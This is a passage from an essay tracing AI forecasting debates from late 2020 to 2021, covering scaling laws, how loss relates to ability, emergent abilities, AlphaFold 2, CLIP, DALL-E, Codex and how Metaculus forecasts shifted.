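Alexander offered indirect evidence on that question. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a person would take to do the tasks that the systems can complete. Systems could already do tasks that take people seconds and were progressing through tasks that take hours, but they were not AGI, so he rejected the shortest horizon. He also doubted that a horizon of years was necessary, since people divide most projects into shorter pieces. That leaves a horizon of hours to days, which is near the middle of Cotra's anchors and by itself gives almost the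 same date as all of them combined.

He admits that this may have been luck, and there is good reason to think so. The evolution anchor was based on the assumption that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The computation nematodes do has little obvious connection with how human intelligence arose. Averaging estimates reduces error when each is relevant to the question, but the errors in two irrelevant estimates can cancel out only by accident.

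Alexander also found no sign of the new kind of method that Yudkowsky had expected. Critics on LessWrong replied that one had appeared in 2024, when developers began to get large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. A forecast based on training compute leaves out those gains. A defender of Cotra answered that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it added perhaps two years of progress and left the long-run trend largely unchanged. If current forecasts are any guide, Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come earlier than the 2050s, but so far the main reason has been faster progress with existing methods.

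A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, then raised a problem that Alexander said he had not heard before. Alexander published it as an open question in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how much less efficient machine learning was than the brain by using comparisons such as artificial kidneys with real ones and solar panels with leaves. Few of these comparisons depend on the algorithms of 2020. They would give nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040, yet the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020.

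Cotra had answered a version of this in 2021, when she told Filan that she had made the range of model sizes wide enough to cover ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction. Ten years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 16 at the rate she expected, but by a factor of 59,000 at the rate Epoch AI later found, so her underestimate of algorithmic progress also undermined this answer. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), avoids the difficulty by leaving biology out. It still forecasts when developers will have enough effective compute, but uses METR's measurements of existing systems to estimate how much they need.

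## Late 2020 to 2021: from lower loss to useful ability

Cotra built her forecast on compute partly because people disagreed so much about how capable existing AI was. Forecasters who started from the scaling laws had a similar problem, because nobody had a tested formula for what a model with a given loss could do. Gwern tried to infer ability from loss by arguing about what good prediction requires, while Lukas Finnveden tried extrapolating GPT-3's test scores. nostalgebraist doubted that people were interpreting those scores correctly.

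### The last fraction of a bit

Gwern believed that the last small reductions in loss, just before a model predicts text as well as people do, require the most intelligence. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned which pronouns go with which names gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds 1 bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning pronouns perfectly lowers the loss by about 0.014 bits per character here, and by less in text where few sentences pose such a choice. Gwern estimated that subtler mistakes, such as treating a dead character as alive, change the average loss per character by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. He compared them to a single bad decision among the millions in a person's life, which can lead to prison.

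The idea was older than GPT-3. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of a text and estimated from their guesses that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. By 1996 a program that counted short sequences of characters had reached 1.46. In a 2011 paper that Gwern quotes, Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn grammar and the nature of the world from the gap of about 0.2 bits per character between people and such programs.

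These examples show that a tiny fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability, but it doesn't have to, because a model could save the same 0.014 bits by memorising more place names. If the valuable abilities do come last, they will also take the most compute to reach. According to the compute formula fitted to the GPT-3 models, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats from GPT-3's level takes about 3.5 times as much compute. The same reduction from 1.24 nats, the loss projected for a thousand times GPT-3's compute, takes almost 6 times as much.

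### Bits, nats and the human level

Gwern reported that the loss had halved, using figures in different units. In the same units, the loss fell by about 25%. The two figures also come from different collections of web text. On GPT-3's own test text, a model of GPT-2's size had a loss of about 2.2 nats, which makes the fall about 21%.

Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, nearly halved, from about 10 to 5.6. At a loss of 1.24 nats it would be about 3.5, a similar proportional drop.

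The size of the improvement also depended heavily on the text. Gwern collected the available perplexities in a footnote, and the falls in loss below follow from them:

| Test | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-3 perplexity | Fall in loss | Human perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (a different set for each model) | About 10 | 5.6 | 25% | Unknown |
| Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of English text | 35.7 | 20.5 | 16% | Unknown |
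| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 8.6 | 3.0 | 49% | 1–2 |
| One Billion Word | 43 | Not tested | – | 12 |

The loss on LAMBADA did halve, but the figures for human perplexity are too unreliable to show how far GPT-3 still was from human performance. The figure of 12 for One Billion Word is a long extrapolation. The range of 1 to 2 for LAMBADA comes from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, and Gwern could not find a source for it. When GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt, its perplexity on LAMBADA dropped to 1.92, which is within that range.

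Gwern's figure of 0.7 bits per character for people can't be right for the same text as the assumption behind his 2027 and 2038 dates, that people's loss was half of GPT-3's. English text has roughly 1.4 tokens per word. If a word and the space after it take up about 5.6 characters, a token covers four characters, and GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token, or 2.50 bits, is about 0.62 bits per character. Half of that is about 0.31, well below 0.7. If the 0.7 is closer, GPT-3 already predicted text slightly better than people by this rough conversion, and a model can match people's average loss and still be unable to do much of what they do with language.

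Researchers can avoid part of the confusion by measuring loss per byte (in English, a byte is usually one character). DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), does this because loss per token depends on how a particular model splits the text.

Even in a common unit, loss is a poor guide to ability when the training text differs. In one experiment in *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the large text collection of that name, the researchers trained the same kind of model on 40-gigabyte samples from three sources:

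| Training text | Loss on the Pile, bits per byte | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.94 | 50.1% |
| CC-100, filtered web pages | 1.33 | 49.7% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 1.13 | 43.8% |

The model trained on filtered pages had the highest loss on the Pile but did almost as well on LAMBADA as the model trained on the Pile, which had the lowest loss. The model trained on unfiltered pages had a lower loss than the filtered-page model but a worse LAMBADA score. Familiar text gave the Pile-trained model an advantage in the loss comparison, but that doesn't explain the difference between the other two.

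### Extending GPT-3's scores

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, tried to measure how ability depends on loss. He plotted the GPT-3 paper's test scores for eight models against each model's loss. Plotting them against size would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text. That was more than the scaling laws recommended for the small models, so they were unusually good for their size. His method assumed that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, regardless of their size and amount of training.

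He sorted the tests into 11 categories, including translation, trivia, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled the scores so that guessing scored 0 and the best possible result scored 1. For example, if a model gets 60% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25% and the best possible score is 95%, its rescaled score is (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 0.5.

Most categories improved at similar rates, roughly in straight lines against the logarithm of the loss, and GPT-3 scored about as well as one would predict from the smaller models. OpenAI's average had curved upwards at the end, but Finnveden found that this was largely because ten of the tests were arithmetic. When he gave each category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose quickly, and Adversarial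 NLI, where they had barely begun to rise.

To project further, Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves that flatten near the top. He considered the S-curves the more sensible guess, though more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. He then used Kaplan and colleagues' formula for size and data to work out what each level of loss would cost. For nearly perfect scores across the tests, his estimates were:

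| Assumption | Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The least that might be enough | 1,000 times | $1 billion |
| More likely than not to be enough | 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| The same, after better software and allowing for obstacles such as a shortage of text | – | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| The same, after 5–10 more years of cheaper hardware | – | $1 billion to $10 billion |

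He thought a model this good would be more than enough to automate appointment booking, citation searches, much customer service and some routine programming, though companies might take years to adopt it. It would probably not be enough to automate most human work, so he had projected when a useful language model would arrive, but not when AGI would.

Finnveden's curves approached the top at about the parameter count that Cotra's report had given as its median for a transformative model, and he took this as some evidence that her median was roughly right. It is weak evidence, because many different results would have fit her 80% range, which ran from 3 × 10^11 parameters, less than twice GPT-3's size, to 10^18.

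He had plenty of doubts about the tests too. Models often do well by picking up statistical patterns that people don't notice. Designers respond by throwing out questions that an existing model can answer, so the difficulty of a test depends on when someone made it. None of the tests required long-term planning or new scientific ideas. He would not have been impressed by a fine-tuned model that matched people on one test, but he thought it would be much more significant if a single model matched them on nearly all the tests after seeing at most a hundred examples of each.

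Finnveden checked the trend again when GPT-4 came out in 2023. OpenAI had published comparable scores on only four of the tests, and on average they fell where he expected. GPT-4 did better than projected on school science questions and worse on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading comprehension with arithmetic. This was not a clean test of the 2020 projection, because he had since refitted his curves to include PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, and switched to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. He also had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Still, the result suggests that average scores on familiar tests were fairly predictable over a roughly 65-fold increase in compute.

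### Why larger models might disappoint

nostalgebraist was less sure that rising scores meant rising intelligence. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, reduced the enthusiasts' case to four claims:

- Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and text, without new ideas.
- The loss could go on falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
- A model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities. It could, for instance, write a textbook of advanced mathematics.
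- Models become more capable quickly enough, as their loss falls, for affordable increases in scale to matter.

He accepted all of this except the claim about speed. The scaling laws are relevant to the next few years if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but not if it takes 10^100 times. The abilities that matter for AGI might also come from a final reduction in loss too small for any ordinary test set to detect. Gwern's belief that the last bits require the most intelligence makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

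Enthusiasts believed progress was fast because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist replied that nobody had measured the difference properly. Larger models get better both at working out what a prompt asks for and at doing it, and people tend to attribute the whole gain to the ability being tested.

The blogger janus found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often output a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. An average score can't distinguish a set of mediocre translations from a mixture of good ones and blanks. janus also found that adding examples to a clear enough instruction brought no improvement, so OpenAI's examples had mostly served to tell GPT-3 to translate, which it could already do well.

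nostalgebraist preferred tests that work like a maze with food at the end, where an animal has a reason to use any ability it has. Fine-tuning comes close to this, because it trains the model directly on the task. He noted that GPT-3, working from prompts, did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large with a five-hundredth of its parameters. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested, or the extra parameters had added little. He first wrote that no one knew which. In November he corrected this, having learned of a method called P-tuning, which optimises the prompt mathematically. It had made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, but he knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

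He also theorized that a growing model becomes passable at everything before it becomes very good at anything. Doubling the probability of the right token lowers the loss on it by 0.69 nats, whether the probability rises from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%, so training rewards a model most for fixing its worst weaknesses. On this view, GPT-2 already had most of GPT-3's abilities in an unreliable form, and making the model larger made failures rarer.

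This matched his experience of running a bot on the blogging site Tumblr with models of 774 million, 1.5 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion parameters. He had read a large share of the bot's more than 80,000 posts. He could hardly notice each upgrade, though the largest model seemed a little smarter than the smallest, and he couldn't name anything new the bot had learned to do. GPT-3 wrote sensibly for longer but still became incoherent. In one sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later appears alive in the hospital wing.

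Reading many samples is useful, but it is a better way to notice bad prose than to measure knowledge. janus, who had also used these models a great deal, disagreed with nostalgebraist about where scaling would lead. nostalgebraist expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate most routine language work but remain comparatively weak at abstract reasoning and achieve little with it. In 2026, AI systems solve research-level mathematics, which goes beyond what nostalgebraist predicted. But developers also trained these systems by reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them whether a lower loss alone would have been enough.

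### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If nostalgebraist was right, abilities should improve gradually as models grow, without sudden jumps at a particular size. In his July draft, arithmetic was the only exception he knew of. In November he added that he had overlooked early results from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. Its organisers had shown two tasks on which performance rose smoothly and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

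Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One example was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had scored no better than chance on it, but the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed because of its left-to-right design, yet PaLM had the same kind of design. The result gave forecasters a reason not to treat a score at chance level as evidence of a permanent limit.

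Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer counts, the score is that probability raised to the fifth power:

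| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

When only a fully correct sum counts, steady improvement at getting each digit right looks like a long period of failure followed by rapid success. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

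nostalgebraist had noticed something similar with American presidents. Henighan and colleagues had reported that small models answered "George Washington" whether the question was about the first president or the second, and that only models of about 3 billion parameters told them apart. He gave smaller models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at how they ranked the possible next names. The right name was often among the top ten, even when it wasn't first. A test that looked only at the first choice would have concluded that the model didn't know.

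In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, janus used the arithmetic of the digits to argue the opposite. If a task takes 100 steps and a model performs each step correctly 90% of the time, it finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A gradual improvement in accuracy per step therefore takes the model from useless to useful. nostalgebraist said he hadn't thought of this. He pointed out that the jump occurs only where accuracy per step passes through the right range, and that in ordinary writing an odd choice of word needn't ruin the rest.

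The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a jump. A bank that needs correct sums has no use for partly correct ones, so the jump matters to it even if a measure that gives partial credit improves smoothly. A forecaster can use the smooth curve as advance warning, but must choose the right measure before the jump occurs, and Schaeffer and colleagues mostly chose theirs afterwards.

### Predicting scores in advance

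OpenAI did make one such prediction. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of short programming problems. The forecast was close, but OpenAI left out the hardest problems and acknowledged that some abilities remained difficult to predict.

Later studies disagree about how often this works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could completely alter the trend. However, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula predicted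 accuracy on several common benchmarks directly from compute when the ratio of text to parameters was fixed. This worked better than predicting the loss first and using it to predict accuracy, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. Their largest models had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of GPT-3's size.

The results are compatible. A developer who changes only a model's scale can often predict its scores on a familiar test, but a forecaster in 2020 needed to predict abilities that no one had yet tested, in models that companies would train on different text and by different methods. No study has shown that loss alone is enough to make such predictions.

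### From test scores to paid work

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not have been enough to predict when AI would do people's jobs. When GPT-3 appeared, fine-tuned systems were already within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE, but they could not do an office worker's job. Readers had trouble telling GPT-3's short news articles from real ones, but a reporter also has to decide what is newsworthy, find people who know about it and judge which of them to believe.

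The kind of mistake a model makes matters as much as the number. nostalgebraist compared two students who each get half the questions on a mathematics test right. One has mastered half the topics, while the other knows them all but fails at random. An employer can give the first student work on the topics they know, but has to check everything the second one does. He thought language models failed more like the second. If so, a model that scores 90% might save little labour, because someone must still look for the 10% it got wrong.

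A much larger model might pass every test and still be too expensive for small, routine jobs unless computing became cheaper. Finnveden calculated that a model priced at one cent per word would cost as much as a person paid about $10 an hour to read or write 15 words a minute.

Researchers now try to measure work more directly. METR, using mostly software tasks, estimates the length of task, in skilled people's time, that a system completes half the time. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to set tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's results with a person's without knowing which was which. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. These measures are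 closer to employment than a reading test, but their tasks are still well defined, and in many jobs working out what needs doing is a large part of the work.

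## November 2020 to August 2021: AlphaFold 2, CLIP, DALL-E and Codex

While Finnveden and nostalgebraist were arguing about what GPT-3's scores meant, DeepMind and OpenAI presented four systems that went beyond ordinary text. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins. OpenAI's CLIP recognised images, DALL-E drew them, and Codex wrote programs. The three OpenAI systems are relevant to the scaling hypothesis because they adapted the approach behind GPT-3 to other data. AlphaFold 2 is evidence for a different claim, that deep learning can solve a hard scientific problem when specialists design a network for it.

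### A fifty-year-old problem in biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory takes months or years, and by 2020 biologists had done it for about 100,000 of the billions of proteins whose sequences they knew. For more than fifty years they had tried to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

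A contest called CASP has measured their progress every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just found and not yet published. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, teams typically get three weeks to send in their predictions. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, and the next best method had 2.8. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. For comparison, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the width of a carbon atom as about 1.4 ångströms.

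Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to assess the entries, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). John Moult, one of CASP's founders, said in Nature's *‘It will change everything’* that "in some sense the problem is solved". Others objected to such statements, for example in the blog post *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020). Jumper and colleagues claimed to have solved only part of the folding problem, predicting the final shape. AlphaFold 2 was also much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related proteins to compare, and it was weak on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other chains.

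AlphaFold 2 drew heavily on what biologists already knew. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together, so a table of related proteins from many species gives clues about which parts of the chain are close to each other. The review *Starting at Go* explains that researchers had used this idea for years. AlphaFold 2 took such a table as part of its input. DeepMind also built geometry into the network. No side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined, so the network revises its information about each pair of amino acids using the pairs that complete a triangle with it.

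Size had little to do with the result. DeepMind trained the network on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, or some 34,000 core-hours, while GPT-3 needed an estimated 2.9 million chip-hours. The chips differ, but not nearly enough to account for that gap. DeepMind had also replaced the system it entered in the previous contest with a completely different one instead of enlarging it.

AlphaFold 2 therefore fits the view Gwern attributed to DeepMind, that researchers have to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence. It is also an awkward example for *The Bitter Lesson*, because the winning team built its understanding of the problem into the program. The network still learned a good deal itself. For example, it placed hydrogen bonds correctly without being given a rule for scoring them.

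A program that speeds up biology matters more to forecasts of transformative AI than to forecasts of AGI. But protein structure prediction had 100,000 solved examples and an exact measure of error, which few research problems have, and people had already decided it was worth solving.

### From text to images

OpenAI announced CLIP and DALL-E together in January 2021. It trained CLIP on 400 million images collected from the web with their accompanying text. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained the networks to match images with their captions in batches of 32,768 pairs. To sort photographs of animals, a user writes "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and CLIP picks the caption that best matches each picture.

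The main test was ImageNet, in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP got 76.2% right. That equalled ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, none of which CLIP had used. An earlier system that matched the photographs with short phrases had scored 11.5%, and the best system trained on the labelled photographs reached 88.4%. Networks trained on ImageNet are much less accurate on sketches or on photographs from other sources, and CLIP reduced this loss of accuracy by up to 75%.

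Alex Irpan had moved his AGI forecast by only a few years in 2020, partly because he thought learning without labels might work much worse outside language. CLIP was some evidence against this concern, because nobody had to label its images by hand, though it still depended on captions people had written.

Like language models, CLIP improved predictably with scale. Its average error across 36 sets of images fell in a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute rose 44-fold, although results on individual tests were much more erratic. Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times as much compute to match the best specialised systems overall, which they called infeasible on the hardware of the time. The two largest training runs they describe used about a fortieth and an eleventh of GPT-3's chip-hours, so a thousandfold increase would have required 25 to 90 times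 as many chip-hours as GPT-3.

CLIP used a different training method from GPT's. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict each caption word for word, as GPT would. It learned the ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a model that predicted which words a caption contained, ignoring their order. Matching whole captions to images was four times as efficient as this second method. By these figures, the GPT method would have needed about twelve times the compute for the same result. A supporter of the scaling hypothesis can treat this as one more simple improvement, but researchers still had to discover it.

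CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple statistical method applied directly to the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in its training data. They concluded that CLIP had done little to fix deep learning's tendency to fail on unfamiliar material, and that its training data instead covered so much that few things were unfamiliar. CLIP was trained on 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, which would take 405 years to view at one a second. François Chollet's complaint that a high score can come from vast experience applies to CLIP as much as to GPT-3.

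DALL-E stayed closer to GPT. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate network to compress each image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. They appended these to the caption's tokens and trained a 12-billion-parameter Transformer on 250 million such sequences. The model generates an image by continuing a caption with image tokens, as GPT-3 continues a sentence with words.

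People compared DALL-E's pictures with those of a leading specialised system, using captions from a standard collection called MS-COCO. They judged DALL-E's picture more realistic 90% of the time and a better match for the caption 93% of the time, though only the other system had trained on that collection's captions. However, each DALL-E picture was the one CLIP ranked highest out of 512 attempts. On a collection of bird photographs, DALL-E did far worse than the specialised systems.

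Some of DALL-E's abilities surprised the researchers. Given a photograph of a cat for the top of the picture and a prompt for the same cat as a sketch below, it could sometimes draw the sketch, a task that had previously required purpose-built programs. It was less reliable at matching descriptions to objects. When prompted for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put both animals in sweaters.

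Ramesh and colleagues concluded only that scale "may be a useful driver for progress on this task". They had compared one large model with smaller systems of other designs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of data and method. Later work supports them in part. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes Parti, a 20-billion-parameter Transformer that produced photorealistic pictures. But by 2022 diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, had taken over image generation. Gwern wrote that no one had expected them to become dominant. People who predicted in 2021 that computers would soon draw well were right, but the prediction that this would take no new ideas was less accurate.

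Ethan Perez had put the chance of adding vision to a human-level language model at two in three, and expected it to take two to six years. CLIP and DALL-E came five months after his forecast, before any language model had reached human level. They covered only part of what he had in mind. Neither could discuss a picture, because CLIP could only choose among supplied captions and DALL-E could only generate images.

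### Programs that pass their tests

In July 2021, OpenAI published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, a family of GPT models trained to write software. To make Codex, OpenAI took models of up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A descendant of Codex powers Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

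To test it, they wrote 164 problems by hand, because GitHub already contained answers to many existing ones. Each problem describes a short program, and an answer counts only if it passes a set of automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt. The paper's summary gives GPT-3's score as 0%, but the model in that comparison was a GPT with 12 billion parameters, not the full GPT-3. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of them. The detailed results put this figure slightly higher:

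| Parameters in Codex | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The loss on code followed a power law too. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by 26%, compared with 16% for the web text that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The number of working programs also rose smoothly with model size, which is better evidence for the scaling hypothesis than a falling loss alone.

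Two other results in the paper are less favourable to the scaling hypothesis. First, the kind of training data mattered at least as much as model size. Codex with 300 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-J, an open model twenty times as large whose training text was only 8% code. Second, starting Codex from a trained GPT model rather than from scratch made it learn faster but did not improve its final performance. Chen and colleagues had expected a model already trained on English to do better, since the problems are in English, and suggested that the huge amount of code had made the earlier training redundant. If scale is to produce general intelligence, what a model learns in one field should help it in others, but here it only made training faster.

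Codex's failures were concentrated on the hard problems. If it had a 28.8% chance of solving every problem on a single attempt, 100 attempts would almost always include a success, but nearly 30% of the problems remained unsolved after 100 attempts. Its single-attempt success rates on three problems printed in the paper were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. In nostalgebraist's comparison of two students, Codex was at least partly like the one who has mastered some topics, rather than the one who fails at random.

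Codex also did badly when a task had several steps. Chen and colleagues tested it on chains of simple instructions, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each added instruction divided the success rate by two or three. At a factor of 2.5, adding four instructions cuts the rate to about a fortieth. A programmer who can carry out two instructions in a row can carry out six. The result showed that Codex still had far to go, but not that progress would be slow, because a modest gain in accuracy per step can make long tasks feasible, as janus had argued.

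When the code in the prompt contained subtle mistakes, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, apparently because it was continuing in the same style. This gap grew with model size, and Chen and colleagues expected further scaling to widen it. They classified the problem as a failure to do what the user wants, separate from a lack of ability.

### The larger model that did not appear

All of these systems were smaller than GPT-3, and DALL-E and Codex had about a fifteenth of its parameters. By the usual rule for estimating compute, training Codex on code took about 83 petaflop/s-days, roughly 2% of GPT-3's total, not counting the GPT model it started from. OpenAI had shown that its approach worked on more kinds of data, but the forecasts based on scale depended on what a model larger than GPT-3 would do, which it had not shown.

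In July 2021, a LessWrong user posted a question titled *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near?* and asked readers to imagine that AGI had arrived within ten years and explain, in hindsight, why this should have been obvious. The title seems to echo a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. When someone told him that people had naturally believed the sun went round the earth because it looked that way, he asked how it would have looked if the earth had been turning.

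One answer was a fictional history dated 12 July 2031. In it, AGI's approach was already "blatantly obvious" by 2021 because people knew the elements of general intelligence: information about the world, a process that predicts one part of that information from the rest, and a way to correct the model when it is wrong. This is close to how GPT-3 learned. Outside the fiction, the writer gave AGI a "fairly high chance" of arriving within ten years.

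Another participant observed that other groups had imitated GPT-3, but nobody had built a much bigger model, let alone one more than 100 times as big. The participant argued that GPT-3 had cost as much as a company could spend from an ordinary research budget. The next step up in size would cost more, though still little compared with a failed drug or an experimental fusion reactor, and no company believed in scaling enough to pay for it. The participant had expected this and had not changed their view.

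anhinga-anhinga (2021) was more excited, writing in a February 2021 blog post, *9 months since GPT-3 revolution*, that "True AI" could "emerge any moment", perhaps that same year. The post cites AlphaFold 2 as well as GPT-3, and describes AlphaFold 2 as a hybrid built around the Transformer's attention mechanism. It also points out that more than twenty years passed between the invention of convolutional networks in 1989 and AlexNet's success with them, but only three between the Transformer and GPT-3. Two intervals are very little evidence of a trend. The post also gives no earlier forecast, so it shows enthusiasm rather than a measurable change of mind. Metaculus was collecting dated forecasts over the same months, but the median forecast doesn't show which announcement changed it.

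### Evidence that people already expected

Wittgenstein's question applies to any list of signs that AGI is near. A sign is informative only if it would be less likely if AGI were far off. Steady progress and impressive demonstrations can occur a few decades before an invention as well as just before it. The July exercise asked for symptoms on the assumption that AGI was near, without asking how likely they would be if it were far off.

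Probability theory gives a rule for how far a result should move an opinion. The odds on a hypothesis are multiplied by the chance of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its chance if the hypothesis is false. Take Perez's 25% probability that existing methods were enough for AGI, and suppose two people both start from it. Both think that if existing methods are enough, OpenAI has a 95% chance of getting a GPT-style model to work well on images. They differ about what happens if existing methods are not enough. The numbers are invented, but the last two columns follow from them:

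| | Chance of success if existing methods are not enough | Belief that they are enough, after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success either way | 85% | 27% | 10% |
| Expected failure unless they are enough | 30% | 51% | 2% |

As Perez describes his forecast, a rise from 25% to 27% moves the median about two years earlier, from about 2054 to about 2052, and a rise to 51% moves it roughly twenty years earlier. The two people making these different updates have seen the same pictures, and neither has made a mistake.

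The person who expected success would have changed their mind much more if OpenAI had failed. They thought success was 87.5% likely overall, so they had a large chance of a small rise in confidence and a small chance of a large fall. Weighted by those chances, the two cancel exactly. Someone who expects to move their dates earlier after the next announcement should therefore move them now.

Henighan and colleagues had reported power laws for images in October 2020, and the demonstrations of July 2020 had included working code, so by early 2021 there was good reason to expect success in both areas. CLIP, DALL-E and Codex should therefore have made readers who knew this work only slightly more confident in the scaling hypothesis, but they should have made a larger difference to anyone who had thought GPT-3's success depended on some peculiarity of language. AlphaFold 2 was about as likely whether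 or not the scaling hypothesis was true, so it should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of the hypothesis, even if it changed their opinion of what AI could do for science.

The absence of a much larger model was also evidence about when AGI would arrive. Andy Jones had predicted projects a hundred times the size of GPT-3 within months, so each month without one gave anyone who had agreed with him a reason to expect AGI later. People who had shared Gwern's expectation that the other laboratories would hold back had no such reason to change their timelines.

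CLIP, DALL-E and Codex should also not be counted as three separate confirmations, because OpenAI made all of them, with some of the same people and variations on one method. DALL-E even relied on CLIP to choose its best pictures. Once the first had worked, the others were less surprising. OpenAI also decided what to publish, and a company has less reason to announce that its approach did not work on some kind of data.

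## 2020 and 2021 on the forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website that combines the public's forecasts, already had a question open on the date of AGI before GPT-3 appeared. The median forecast moved about 18 years earlier between early 2020 and August 2020, then about 15 years later by October 2021. Both shifts are much larger than Alex Irpan's five-year shift, but they are harder to interpret because new people kept joining.

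### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Each participant answers a question about a date by drawing a probability distribution over the years, which they can change at any time. Metaculus combines the answers into a "Community Prediction", a median in which recent forecasts count for more than old ones. The site hides this figure for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence later ones.

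The site's instructions give an example in which the Community Prediction on a yes-or-no question drops from 70% to 50% in five days because one person joins and another withdraws, without anyone changing their forecast. The example leaves out the extra weight the site gives recent forecasts, which would increase a newcomer's influence.

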